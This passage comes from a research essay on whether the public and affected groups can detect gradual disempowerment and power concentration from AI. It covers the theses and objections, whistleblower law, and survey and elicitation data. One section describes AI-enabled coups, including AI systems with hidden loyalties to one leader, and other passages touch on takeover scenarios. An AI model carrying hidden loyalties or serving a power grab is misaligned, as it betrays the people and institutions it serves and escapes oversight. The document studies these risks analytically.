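| Management | Managers approve AI recommendations they cannot check | Middle managers, company boards | Whether a firm that overruled its AI could survive |
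| Culture | AI-made articles, songs and companions | Writers, musicians, teachers, parents | How far AI has changed what people want |
| Public administration | Staff lose discretion, and claimants find nobody who can change a decision | Clerks, claimants, advice charities | The state's falling dependence on taxpayers |
| Police and armed forces | Fewer recruits, more automated patrols | Serving officers, protesters | Whether a government could keep power without their cooperation |
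| Links between systems | Lobbying, donations, purchases of media companies | Journalists, campaign groups | Whether each system can still correct the others |

A benefits clerk who used to waive the penalty when a claimant missed an appointment because he was in hospital may find that software now makes that decision. She knows exactly what has changed, probably before any researcher does, but she can't see from her job how much of the government's revenue comes from AI companies. Governments have also often replaced clerks' judgement with fixed rules, mostly without becoming indifferent to their citizens, so what she has seen fits ordinary bureaucracy as well as it fits gradual disempowerment.

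Similarly, a union negotiator can tell that the employer no longer fears a strike, but he can't work out labour's share of national income from his own pay talks, because it depends on everyone else's too.

Some of the hidden facts are totals, which an organisation can look up even if its members can't observe them. Governments publish their tax receipts, so a union's research department or a tax campaign group could work out how much still comes from wages. This gives organised civil society an advantage over a panel of individual citizens. Other hidden facts concern what would happen if somebody tried to change course, and these are much harder to establish. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that goes against its AI's advice and sees the share price fall sharply. Nobody knows whether the directors are still in charge until a board tries to overrule the AI.

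Culture may be the hardest channel to observe from inside, because people judge it by standards they get from it. Someone whose tastes have changed over ten years of AI-made entertainment will generally be happy with her new tastes. Human involvement in work can also be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of situational disempowerment in chatbot use, considers teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams outcompete people working alone, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even though every team still includes a person.

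### Measuring what nobody sees

Kulveit and colleagues propose statistics for several of these hidden quantities. They suggest measuring AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP) separately from the shares that go to labour and capital. They also suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that AI produces, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it.

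AI's share of GDP would reveal much that workers can't see for themselves, but it would also miss many changes they notice. Suppose translation makes up a thousandth of an economy and AI takes over half of it. AI's share of GDP then rises by 0.05 percentage points, which a statistician might dismiss as noise, even though every translator would know what had happened. The share could also rise sharply without weakening anybody's position, for instance if AI companies invented and sold new medicines.

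The statistic also measures how much AI produces without showing who controls it. A high share is a sign of concentrated power if a few shareholders own the systems and decide what to do with the profits, but of disempowerment if nobody can direct the systems any longer.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a good measure of influence would describe only the present. To learn whether people could regain lost influence, somebody has to ask what would happen if they tried.

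Workers may have useful knowledge that is missing from statistics. After a benefits agency has used software for ten years, its remaining staff know whether any of them could still decide a claim by hand. A nurse knows whether the software advises her or whether she now signs whatever it recommends. The nurse's distinction matches one of the research priorities that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* takes from Kulveit and colleagues, which is to tell helpful AI assistance from the displacement of human influence. The paper suggests longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over years, as one way to detect disempowerment before its worst effects. One such study could ask the same offices every few years whether they could still manage without the software. It could find places where going back to working without the software was getting harder,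 though it would not prove that a whole society had passed the point of no return.

### Collapse and smooth decline

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI into two types. *Decisive* risks are abrupt, dire events, such as an AI system seizing control. *Accumulative* risks build up from less severe harms that gradually weaken economic and political systems until they cannot withstand a shock. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario, a "perfect storm" in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and rights violations slowly converge and cause an irreversible collapse.

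Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar scenario into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact so that the whole is much worse than the sum of its parts, and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. He argues only that each claim is plausible enough to explore, and he deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong.

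Affected groups are well placed to support the first of these claims. A union can document job losses, a civil liberties group can document surveillance, and election monitors can document disinformation. Interactions between these harms are harder to spot because no single organisation covers them. For instance, surveillance at work might reveal which employees are organising against job losses, and a coalition would be more likely to make that connection than a union or a privacy group alone. The claim about catastrophe is a forecast, and nobody has much experience of events on that scale.

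Kasirzadeh's scenario would probably be easier to see coming than Kulveit's. A society heading for collapse is likely to suffer frauds, cyberattacks and financial crises, and people complain about those. Kulveit's scenario could end in a civilisation that runs smoothly with little regard for the people in it, and public services might improve every year until then.

Bales also assumes that no single actor will dominate the world and that change will stay slow enough for people to engage with it. Those assumptions favour participation, because they mean that groups have time to compare what they have seen and that somebody has the power to respond.

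### Objections to the thesis

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes from 2025, he argues that the convincing versions either require misaligned AI, which pursues goals its users don't share, or end with power concentrated among a few humans. People would still own capital after their labour lost its value, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems what was coming, and are few enough to coordinate. Davidson guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

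Defenders of the thesis reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives on dividends loses her income if she loses her shares. They add that people can keep formal rights without having real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. Similarly, an AI system could serve a ministry faithfully while the minister became a figurehead.

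Ordinary workers and citizens could do little to find out by observation whether a small elite is keeping the power they have lost or is losing its own as well. In both cases, workers and citizens lose bargaining power first and political influence later. Only people close to that elite could see the difference.

Davidson also thinks people can deal with these problems as they emerge. By the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes apparent, it may be too late, but a slow process leaves time to understand it and use AI against it. He therefore suggests leaving much of the work until later. This works only if somebody notices the problems in time, which makes early reports from affected groups more important.

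Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* answers objections of this sort, which he compares to a shell game because each one moves the problem to another system. For example, people who worry about the economy rely on the state to regulate it, and people who worry about the state rely on culture to influence it. Each answer is reasonable, but all these systems are coming to depend less on humans at the same time. Kulveit has found this pattern especially common among people who work on a single domain. A union official might make the same mistake, since he may know one system well and count on another to correct it.

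Jedlička objects that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than weavers did. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries, because the European Union's stronger protection for workers might absorb shocks that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

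Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain a revolt. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The Luddites also had looms to attack, whereas people whose share of influence falls in a growing economy have no such target. Resistance does not show that people have identified the risk correctly, since a movement could slow disempowerment for mistaken reasons. Jedlička notes that mobilisation depends less on the actual cause of layoffs than on whom the public holds responsible.

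Some critics question whether disempowerment would be bad. Davidson thinks aligned AI could make many decisions better than selfish and incompetent humans do, and that refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. Someone who agrees with him would believe the clerk's report that software now makes her decisions, but would consider the change an improvement.

### When a small group seizes power

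Davidson worries more about people who take power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the same dependence on human cooperation as Kulveit and colleagues. In the past, anyone who seized power needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. AI that could do their work might not refuse. The three are concerned about AI systems that openly serve one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group that keeps the most powerful capabilities to itself. Such a coup would usually count as misuse, but the conditions for it, such as who has access to the best systems, are structural.

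Outsiders would see little of a coup being prepared with AI that has hidden loyalties. Millions of people can see some evidence of falling bargaining power over many years, but perhaps only a handful of engineers would know about a hidden loyalty, and the public might learn of it on the day of the coup. Citizens and journalists could notice some of the preparations, such as a government buying all its military AI from one company or exempting that AI from independent audits. Finding out whom a system actually obeys would require access to the system or to the people who trained it.

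Workers who could notice this risk include employees of AI laboratories. The usual case for participation leaves them out because it contrasts affected groups with developers. Officials and military officers who use the systems may also see signs of it. Laboratory employees often own shares in their company, which gives them a reason to ignore problems. Their numbers may also shrink as companies use AI to do more of their research, leaving fewer engineers to notice a problem and warn others, just as automation removes soldiers who could refuse an order.

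### What the law protects

Employees who do notice something may lose a lot by speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher. In 2024 he risked nearly 2 million dollars in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't cover many of the risks they feared, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and these risks were legal.

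In August 2026, whistleblower protection in the United States was still patchy. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, protects people who disclose safety risks, but according to Sayidali and colleagues, only above a "catastrophic" threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars in damage. A violent coup might meet that threshold. A slow transfer of influence to one company would not cause injuries or property damage, so the law would probably not protect an employee who reported it. Most other states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers any "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only for government employees. An official who discovered a hidden loyalty in a government AI system might therefore be better protected than an engineer who saw the company build it.

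Several proposals would narrow this gap, though none had become law by then. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" test to AI companies' employees and include dangers to national security. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered a similar text that included contractors as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The same month, Rep. Obernolte's office circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which also has a section against retaliation. Hidden loyalties would fit the "substantial and specific" test fairly well, but an employee who feared that her company was becoming too powerful to regulate would find it harder to name a specific danger.

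Sayidali and colleagues support the bills but find three gaps. The bills would let a whistleblower defeat a confidentiality agreement in court, but would not ban companies from imposing one. Such agreements deter people who don't know they are unenforceable. Unpaid outside researchers who test AI systems would have no protection. The bills also leave unclear whether taking away an employee's shares would count as retaliation.

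Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, and he and his co-authors write as advocates. They state that employees see AI's risks first. Kokotajlo's case and the open letter are good evidence that some employees wanted to warn the public and that companies could penalise them for it, but neither shows whether employees noticed the risks before outsiders did.

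## Surveys: do the public and experts name different risks?

Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of workers and citizens what worries them about AI, and several research teams have asked experts similar questions. If workers and citizens are better than experts at identifying structural risks, they should name these risks more often, or name some that experts miss. The public worries more than experts do about job loss. There is less evidence on power concentration, but it suggests that experts are at least as aware of it as the public.

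### Job loss

The most direct comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October. All the experts had published or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences. Of the adults, 56% were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 25% of the experts. 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years.

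The gap changes when surveys ask about particular occupations. About three quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, but 62% of the experts and 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, perhaps because the experts knew more about self-driving vehicles. It's too early to tell who is right, but if the experts are, most of the public missed a large threat to truck drivers' jobs while worrying more about jobs in general than the experts did.

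The experts also expected to fare better, with 76% thinking AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. This fits the argument that people look hardest for losses they would bear themselves, but it fits equally well with the public exaggerating the risks. Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

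Job loss also came top in a much larger poll by Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov showed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over a list of 20 possible harms from AI. Respondents flagged the ones that concerned them and rated how worried they were. The most common worries were job loss (64%), becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). These figures include people with any level of worry, so they aren't comparable with Pew's, which include only people who were extremely or very concerned.

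People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten percentage points more likely to be worried about job loss than people with a high-school education or less. Their work overlaps more with what AI can do, so they may have sensed that their jobs were at greater risk. But only 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. We would expect the opposite if contact with AI alerted workers to displacement. Daily users may have learned what AI can't do, or they may simply be people who welcome new technology.

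The public's worry has since grown. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and by only five points among people aged 65 and over. This pattern is what we would expect if people were noticing a change that hurts young workers most.

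The surveys give less evidence that young adults noticed the decline early. According to studies in the *International AI Safety Report*, employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall in late 2022. In August 2024, adults under 30 were still less likely than those aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses. By the time of the 2026 survey, researchers had already published the trend. However, Pew's question was about the whole country over 20 years, so a graduate could have noticed fewer openings for people like her without changing her answer.

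### Answers in people's own words

Far fewer people mention job loss when they have to think of a risk themselves. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is a University College London (UCL) survey emailed to 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024, with 4,260 responses analysed. One question asked researchers to answer in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into categories, up to three for each answer. Jobs were named in 7.1%, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Power concentration was named in 3.9%, existential risk in 3.4% and disempowerment in 1.0%.

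Those figures understate concern about structural risks because the team split it among several categories. Adding inequality (3.8%), development for profit (3.2%) and the conduct of technology companies (2.1%) to power concentration and disempowerment gives 14%, more than any single category. The true share is probably a little lower, since some answers are counted more than once.

O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% figure for existential risk as a corrective to a public debate that dwells on extreme threats. But the researchers were asked only for their greatest worry, so a low share does not mean that they dismiss a risk. Someone who wrote "misinformation" may also think that AI could lead to dictatorship or extinction.

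In the survey, 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. This modestly supports the idea that people's social position affects which risks they notice. It also suggests that a more varied group of experts could provide some of what people hope to get from participation.

Pew Research Center (2025) put a similar open question to 5,023 US adults in June 2025, asking them to explain in their own words why they saw AI's risks or benefits as high or low. In *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, Pew reports that 57% rated the risks to society as high, and that the reason they gave most often was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Within this group, 27% gave that reason, 18% cited inaccurate information, 17% loss of human control and 9% job loss, according to New Space Economy (2025), a website that summarised Pew's results. Power concentration is not among the frequent answers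 the website lists.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* collected a still larger set of open answers. For a week in December 2025, the company invited Claude users to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude conducted the interviews, asking first what people hoped AI would do for them and then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude also sorted the answers into categories, and each person could raise several worries. The most common was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Fewer people raised surveillance and privacy (13.1%) or existential risk (6.7%).

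The respondents had all chosen to use Claude and had just described their hopes, so they were probably more favourable to AI than the general public. They were also talking to an AI company's product, which may have made some reluctant to criticise the power of AI companies. None of the 13 main categories is power concentration, so people who feared it might have been counted under governance, surveillance or jobs. Even an open question can obscure a risk if the categories used to sort the answers don't include it.

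The share of people worried about jobs depends heavily on the form of the question:

| Source | Respondents | Form of the question | Share worried about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's poll | Americans, late 2025 | List of 20 harms, at least somewhat worried | 64% |
| McClain and colleagues | US adults, 2024 | List of concerns, extremely or very concerned | 56% |
| McClain and colleagues | AI experts, 2024 | Same list | 25% |
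| Anthropic's interviews | Claude users, December 2025 | Open, any number of worries | 22.3% |
| New Space Economy, from Pew | US adults who rated AI's risks high, June 2025 | Open, main reason | 9% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers, 2024 | Open, greatest worry | 7.1% |

On Pew's list, the public was more than twice as likely as the experts to be highly concerned about jobs. When people had to give one main worry or reason in their own words, the figures for jobs were 9% for the public and 7.1% for experts. The comparison is rough, because Pew's 9% covers only people who rated the risks as high. Still, ordinary people may take job loss more seriously than experts when a pollster mentions it, but not be much more likely to bring it up themselves.

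### What a list does to the answers

Many people who tick a risk on a list would not have mentioned it otherwise. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their greatest worry in their own words, and also gave them a list of negative effects that the UK's Office for National Statistics had shown to the British public in 2023. Researchers and the public both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from the list. But only 4.0% of the researchers named privacy when they answered in their own words, and only 1.1% named the way companies obtain training data.

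After those three harms, the British public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Among the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. The researchers came from many countries and answered a year later than the public, but those based in the UK did not differ substantially from the rest.

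A list also prevents people from naming risks its designers left out. Pew Research Center's 2024 comparison listed inaccurate information, impersonation, misuse of data, loss of human connection, job loss, bias and people not understanding what AI can do. It did not list power concentration, so we can't tell from the results whether the public or the experts worried about it more. And someone who ticks "job loss" is agreeing with a pollster that it is a risk rather than identifying it themselves.

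One advantage of lists is that both groups judge exactly the same statements. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, used a list to survey 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100, where positive numbers mean people considered the development likely or risky.

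| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is influenced by an elite | 52 | 28 | 57 | 45 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 71 | 55 | 62 | 46 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 55 | 25 | 56 | 58 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |

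Averaged over all 71 statements, the public saw considerably more risk than the experts did, at 35 compared with 19. However, the experts considered influence by an elite, the statement closest to power concentration, both more likely and riskier than the public did. The same was true of surveillance in public. The public was much more inclined than the experts to think that humans would lose control of AI.

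These comparisons are fragile. Each of the 119 experts rated only 15 statements, so each statement got only about 25 expert ratings, and a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated risk "for you personally", which is an awkward way to ask about a change in society. Brauner and colleagues also asked about the risk to society, but left those answers out because they followed the personal ones so closely.

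The two groups disagreed much more about whether losing jobs would be bad. On a scale from negative to positive, the experts rated the destruction of many jobs at 3, close to neutral, while the public rated it at −34. The experts also thought it more likely than not that AI would create many jobs, while the public thought it unlikely. Some of the public's extra concern about jobs may therefore come from judging the consequences differently, rather than from noticing something the experts missed.

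### What the experts had already ranked

The strongest evidence that experts know about power concentration is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts rated it among the five most severe AI risks. The anonymous rounds are meant to stop eminent members from dominating and to remove disagreements that come only from reading a question differently. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all.

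For each risk in their field, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. A catastrophe could be financial or political as well as deadly. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no further precautions, and an 11% chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

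The average could be 18% even if few experts gave a figure near it. For example, eight out of ten could have said 5% and the other two 70%. Saeri and colleagues found sharp disagreement about the chance of catastrophe, and they mention power centralisation as one of the risks with no historical record to guide an estimate. They also acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

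The category was also broad. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the category's full name as "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". An expert could therefore have rated it severe because of inequality, without expecting a few people to dominate politics. Loss of human agency and autonomy, which is closer to gradual disempowerment, was a separate category and did not reach the top five.

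All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, after weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random choice would have given each risk 12.5%. In the UCL survey, a much smaller share of researchers (3.9%) named power concentration, but they had to come up with a single worry without a list.

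The two studies also recruited different kinds of experts. The UCL study recruited researchers who had written papers on AI, which might concern image recognition or translation. The Delphi panel had worked on AI's risks, and some of its members did so in civil society organisations. A specialist in image recognition may have thought no more about political power than a member of the public has. Many AI researchers could therefore learn something new about power concentration from public participation, even if specialists in AI risk would learn very little.

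### Why a worry is not a detection

To detect a structural change, a person has to come across some sign of it, connect the sign with AI and be right about the connection. A person can worry about AI without doing any of this. Someone can worry about AI taking jobs because she read an article about it, because she dislikes technology companies, or because her agency has just cut her rate, and her answer to a poll would look the same in each case.

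Anthropic observes that the most common fears in its poll all predate AI. Automation already threatened jobs, for example, and social media already spread misinformation. People who have always expected machines to take jobs will seem to have given early warning whenever a machine takes one. We can credit them with detecting a change only if we know they worried more where it was happening than elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic have begun to check this by comparing users' fears about jobs with measured use of AI.

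In the same poll, YouGov asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Roughly a fifth of the 56% who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with roughly a third of the 44% who did not worry. More than half of the people who expected significant disruption were therefore unworried about depending on AI. Disruption is an imperfect measure of dependency, since losing a spreadsheet program would also disrupt an accountant. Some respondents may also have been worried about their children rather than themselves.

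People may also fail to connect a change with AI because they don't notice the AI. In Pew's 2024 survey, 27% of adults thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 79% of the experts thought people in the United States did. The experts may have overestimated, but if they were even partly right, many people were interacting with AI in services such as banking or social media without recognising it, and could not have reported how it affected them.

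Anthropic's interviews do separate experience from expectation. The company counted a worry as experienced only if the person had lived through the harm or seen it directly, not if they had just heard about it in the news. Of the people who worried about unreliability, 79% had encountered it. By contrast, 4% of all respondents described having seen economic displacement, while another 14% only expected it. Anthropic found that people were generally more speculative about systemic or long-term effects, and suggests that this is because AI adoption is at an early stage. The same pattern would also appear if structural changes were hard for people to see in their own lives.

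### What the public could still add

Specialists already rank power concentration near the top, so finding that more citizens fear it would not help anyone identify it, though it might help politically. In Anthropic's poll, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. This is a judgement about who should hold power, and a government could act on it without believing that the public had found a new risk.

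However, the experts' ranking leaves out much of the detail. One member of the Delphi panel explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which increases their advantage. This describes a mechanism but does not identify which hospitals can no longer change supplier or which employers have stopped negotiating with their staff. People who work there may know, but percentages based on a five-point scale do not record this.

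Four per cent of the 80,508 people interviewed, or about 3,200, said they had experienced or witnessed economic displacement. One technical support specialist reported losing a job in May because the company wanted to replace the role with an AI system. Nobody verified these accounts, and an employer may blame AI for a dismissal it would have made anyway. But researchers could look for occupations, firms or regions that come up unusually often and compare them with employment records.

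Surveys also give affected groups little chance to compare experiences, which might help them identify structural risks. Carmita Wood and the women she met named sexual harassment this way, but a person answering a poll is alone and has a few minutes. Polls also leave out the research departments of unions and campaign groups, which can combine members' reports with public data. The results are therefore better evidence about unorganised individuals than about civil society. Studies in which people write their own scenarios at least let them describe how a harm would come about, which they cannot do by ticking "job loss".

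## Elicitation exercises and open consultations: what participants add

In an elicitation exercise, researchers give participants a task, such as writing a story about life with AI, then sort the answers into categories and count how many fall into each. Several teams have done this with members of the public, who named a wide range of harms, some of them structural. But the teams rarely counted answers about power separately, and none checked whether participants' expectations came true.

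### From a prompt to a category

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They invited equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age bands. The participants were not hostile to AI, since about 85% thought even a much more capable future version should exist.

Participants first read about "Tech-X", an imaginary technology much like the chatbots and image generators of the time, and "Tech-X 10", a version from five to ten years later with expert-level knowledge. They listed tasks that each could do and chose the one they thought would change most. They then described the harm if someone misused AI for that task and the harm if AI did it badly, said who would suffer most, and rated each harm on an eight-point scale. Next, they described what people would lose and gain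 if nobody ever used AI for the task. Finally, they decided whether anyone should develop AI for the task. Half of them finished within about 25 minutes.

One participant, for example, wrote that, without AI, immigrants would find it harder to get help with translation but more people would try to learn the local language. Mun and colleagues classified the loss as "lose assistance" and the gain as "learning skills & knowledge".

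To make these categories, three of the researchers read 80 participants' answers, each drafted a list, and then agreed on a single one. GPT-4, a language model, sorted the remaining answers. The researchers compared its choices with their own for 78 participants whose answers they had already sorted by hand. For the two questions about harm, agreement was 0.66 and 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to show roughly what people worried about, but a category with fewer than 20 answers could easily gain or lose several.

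When participants thought about misuse, 35.3% mentioned social or psychological effects, such as manipulation and misinformation, and 32.5% mentioned economic ones. Half of the economic answers were about people or businesses losing income, including through job loss. Harm to the wider economy, such as shortages or higher costs, appeared in 12.9% of all answers. Distrust in institutions and human extinction each appeared in 5.8% (about 17 answers each).

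Mun and colleagues say these harms complement those in expert taxonomies. Participants raised distrust in institutions, distrust in AI and stalled progress, which the experts had left out or covered in less detail. The experts had discussed environmental harms and the labour behind AI's training data, which few participants mentioned. However, no experts did the exercise, so Mun and colleagues were comparing what people wrote in 25 minutes with what experts had published. Some of the differences may come from the format.

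Distrust in institutions also has less to do with power than it might seem. The participant Mun and colleagues quote expected people to trust medical professionals less. That would be a serious loss, but a hospital can lose its patients' trust without coming to serve the wrong interests, and an institution can be captured even while trust in it stays high.

Power concentration is not among the most common categories, perhaps because of the questions. Participants were asked how each harm would affect "individuals", and the questions divided harm mainly into misuse and failure, much like the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought drew attention away from structure. A participant who believed that AI would do exactly what its owners wanted and make them too powerful to regulate had no obvious place to write that.

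Participants mentioned dependence more often when asked about a world without the AI than when asked about misuse. When asked what people would gain without it, 26.4% said less dependence on technology and 17.6% mentioned job security. When asked about misuse, 9.5% mentioned overreliance. The categories don't match exactly, but people seem to notice dependence more readily when they imagine managing without the technology. Researchers studying gradual disempowerment could ask the same kind of question. They could also reanalyse these answers for concerns about power, because Mun and colleagues have published all of them.

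### Stories, letters and workshops

Other studies have used longer or more social tasks. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) asked people to write short stories about the effects of personal chatbots. *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) had participants write emails asking regulators to ban or expand uses of facial recognition. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) describes workshops held in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia in 2024.

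| Study | Participants | Comparison | Nearest count of structural answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mun and colleagues | 295 people in the US | Published expert taxonomies | 12.9% mentioned harm to the wider economy, 5.8% distrust in institutions |
| Kieslich and colleagues | 106 people in the US | None | 26 of 106 stories described harm to society |
| Bogucka and colleagues | 40 people in the US | A language model given a similar task | 11 of 18 distinct risks were systemic |
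| Ullstein and colleagues | 284 people in six countries | Participants in other countries | Risks grouped but not counted |

A story has an advantage over a survey answer because the writer has to imagine who would do what. Kieslich and colleagues required characters with motives and a plot that led to some effect. Each story had to contain at least 1,000 characters of text, and the writers of the best tenth earned a two-dollar bonus. The researchers started with 135 writers, dropped 15 who had written about something else, and questioned 16 whose stories looked machine-written, 14 of whom withdrew.

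The writers could describe good or bad effects. They were fairly evenly divided about individuals, with 47 stories describing benefits and 40 describing harms. But those who considered society were mostly pessimistic about it, with 26 stories describing harm and only 5 describing a benefit.

At most, those 26 stories were about power, since they also covered misinformation, a falling birth rate and the decline of religion. Some described mass unemployment, often together with the growing power of a few technology companies on which everyone came to depend. This resembles researchers' account of power concentration, and the writers produced it without a list to choose from. Kieslich and colleagues don't report how many stories took this form. The subject may also have kept the number down, since 51 stories were set in private everyday life and only two in politics.

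White participants were more likely than others to describe harm (59% compared with 44%). A simple version of standpoint theory would predict the opposite, because it holds that people lower in a social hierarchy see more of its dangers. However, Kieslich and colleagues regard the result as exploratory because their sample was small. The figures also combine all harms, so they don't show which group was more likely to notice changes in power.

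The emails about facial recognition contained a much larger proportion of structural risks. Bogucka and her co-authors judged 18 of the risks in them realistic and classified 11 as systemic, meaning they affected society more broadly. Participants barely mentioned technical failures or problems in how people use the technology, although these cause most recorded incidents. We would expect roughly this pattern if laypeople had a comparative advantage in identifying structural risks.

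But the task also encouraged it. Someone writing to a regulator will naturally argue from the public interest, and there had already been a long public debate about facial recognition and surveillance. Each of the 18 risks is also a distinct idea, counted once regardless of how many people mentioned it, so we can't compare 11 out of 18 risks with 26 out of 106 stories.

Workshops give people more time to think and a chance to compare experiences. In most of the countries Ullstein and colleagues studied, participants spent six hours on the task. They tried out facial processing technology, chose a question such as what would happen if the police adopted it, and mapped the consequences in small groups. They worried about losing privacy, free expression and self-determination, and about people changing their behaviour. A person who stays away from a protest because a camera might recognise her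 has lost some political influence, even if nobody misuses the footage.

However, the organisers also gave each group cards describing risks from the academic literature, so we can't tell from the results whether participants thought of these risks themselves, remembered them from the news or picked them up from a card. To find out what discussion adds, a researcher could ask participants to list risks alone, then discuss them without cards, and only then read the experts' list.

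### What people add to a machine's list

Language models can also produce lists of risks, and participation is worth less if it mostly repeats those lists. Recruiting a suitable group, running workshops and reading the answers take a lot of work, and using a language model instead can avoid most of it. Paying the participants is a smaller burden. At the hourly rate and typical completion time in *Particip-AI*, all 295 people together would have earned about 1,200 dollars.

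*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI agents using the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants start from an invention, ask what would happen next, and repeat the question for each answer. The inventions were a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people seeking assisted dying with providers. The agents were six copies of one language model, each with a different attitude, such as alarmed, curious or enthusiastic. The researchers recruited 42 experts and 42 laypeople, who worked alone, some with optional help from AI.

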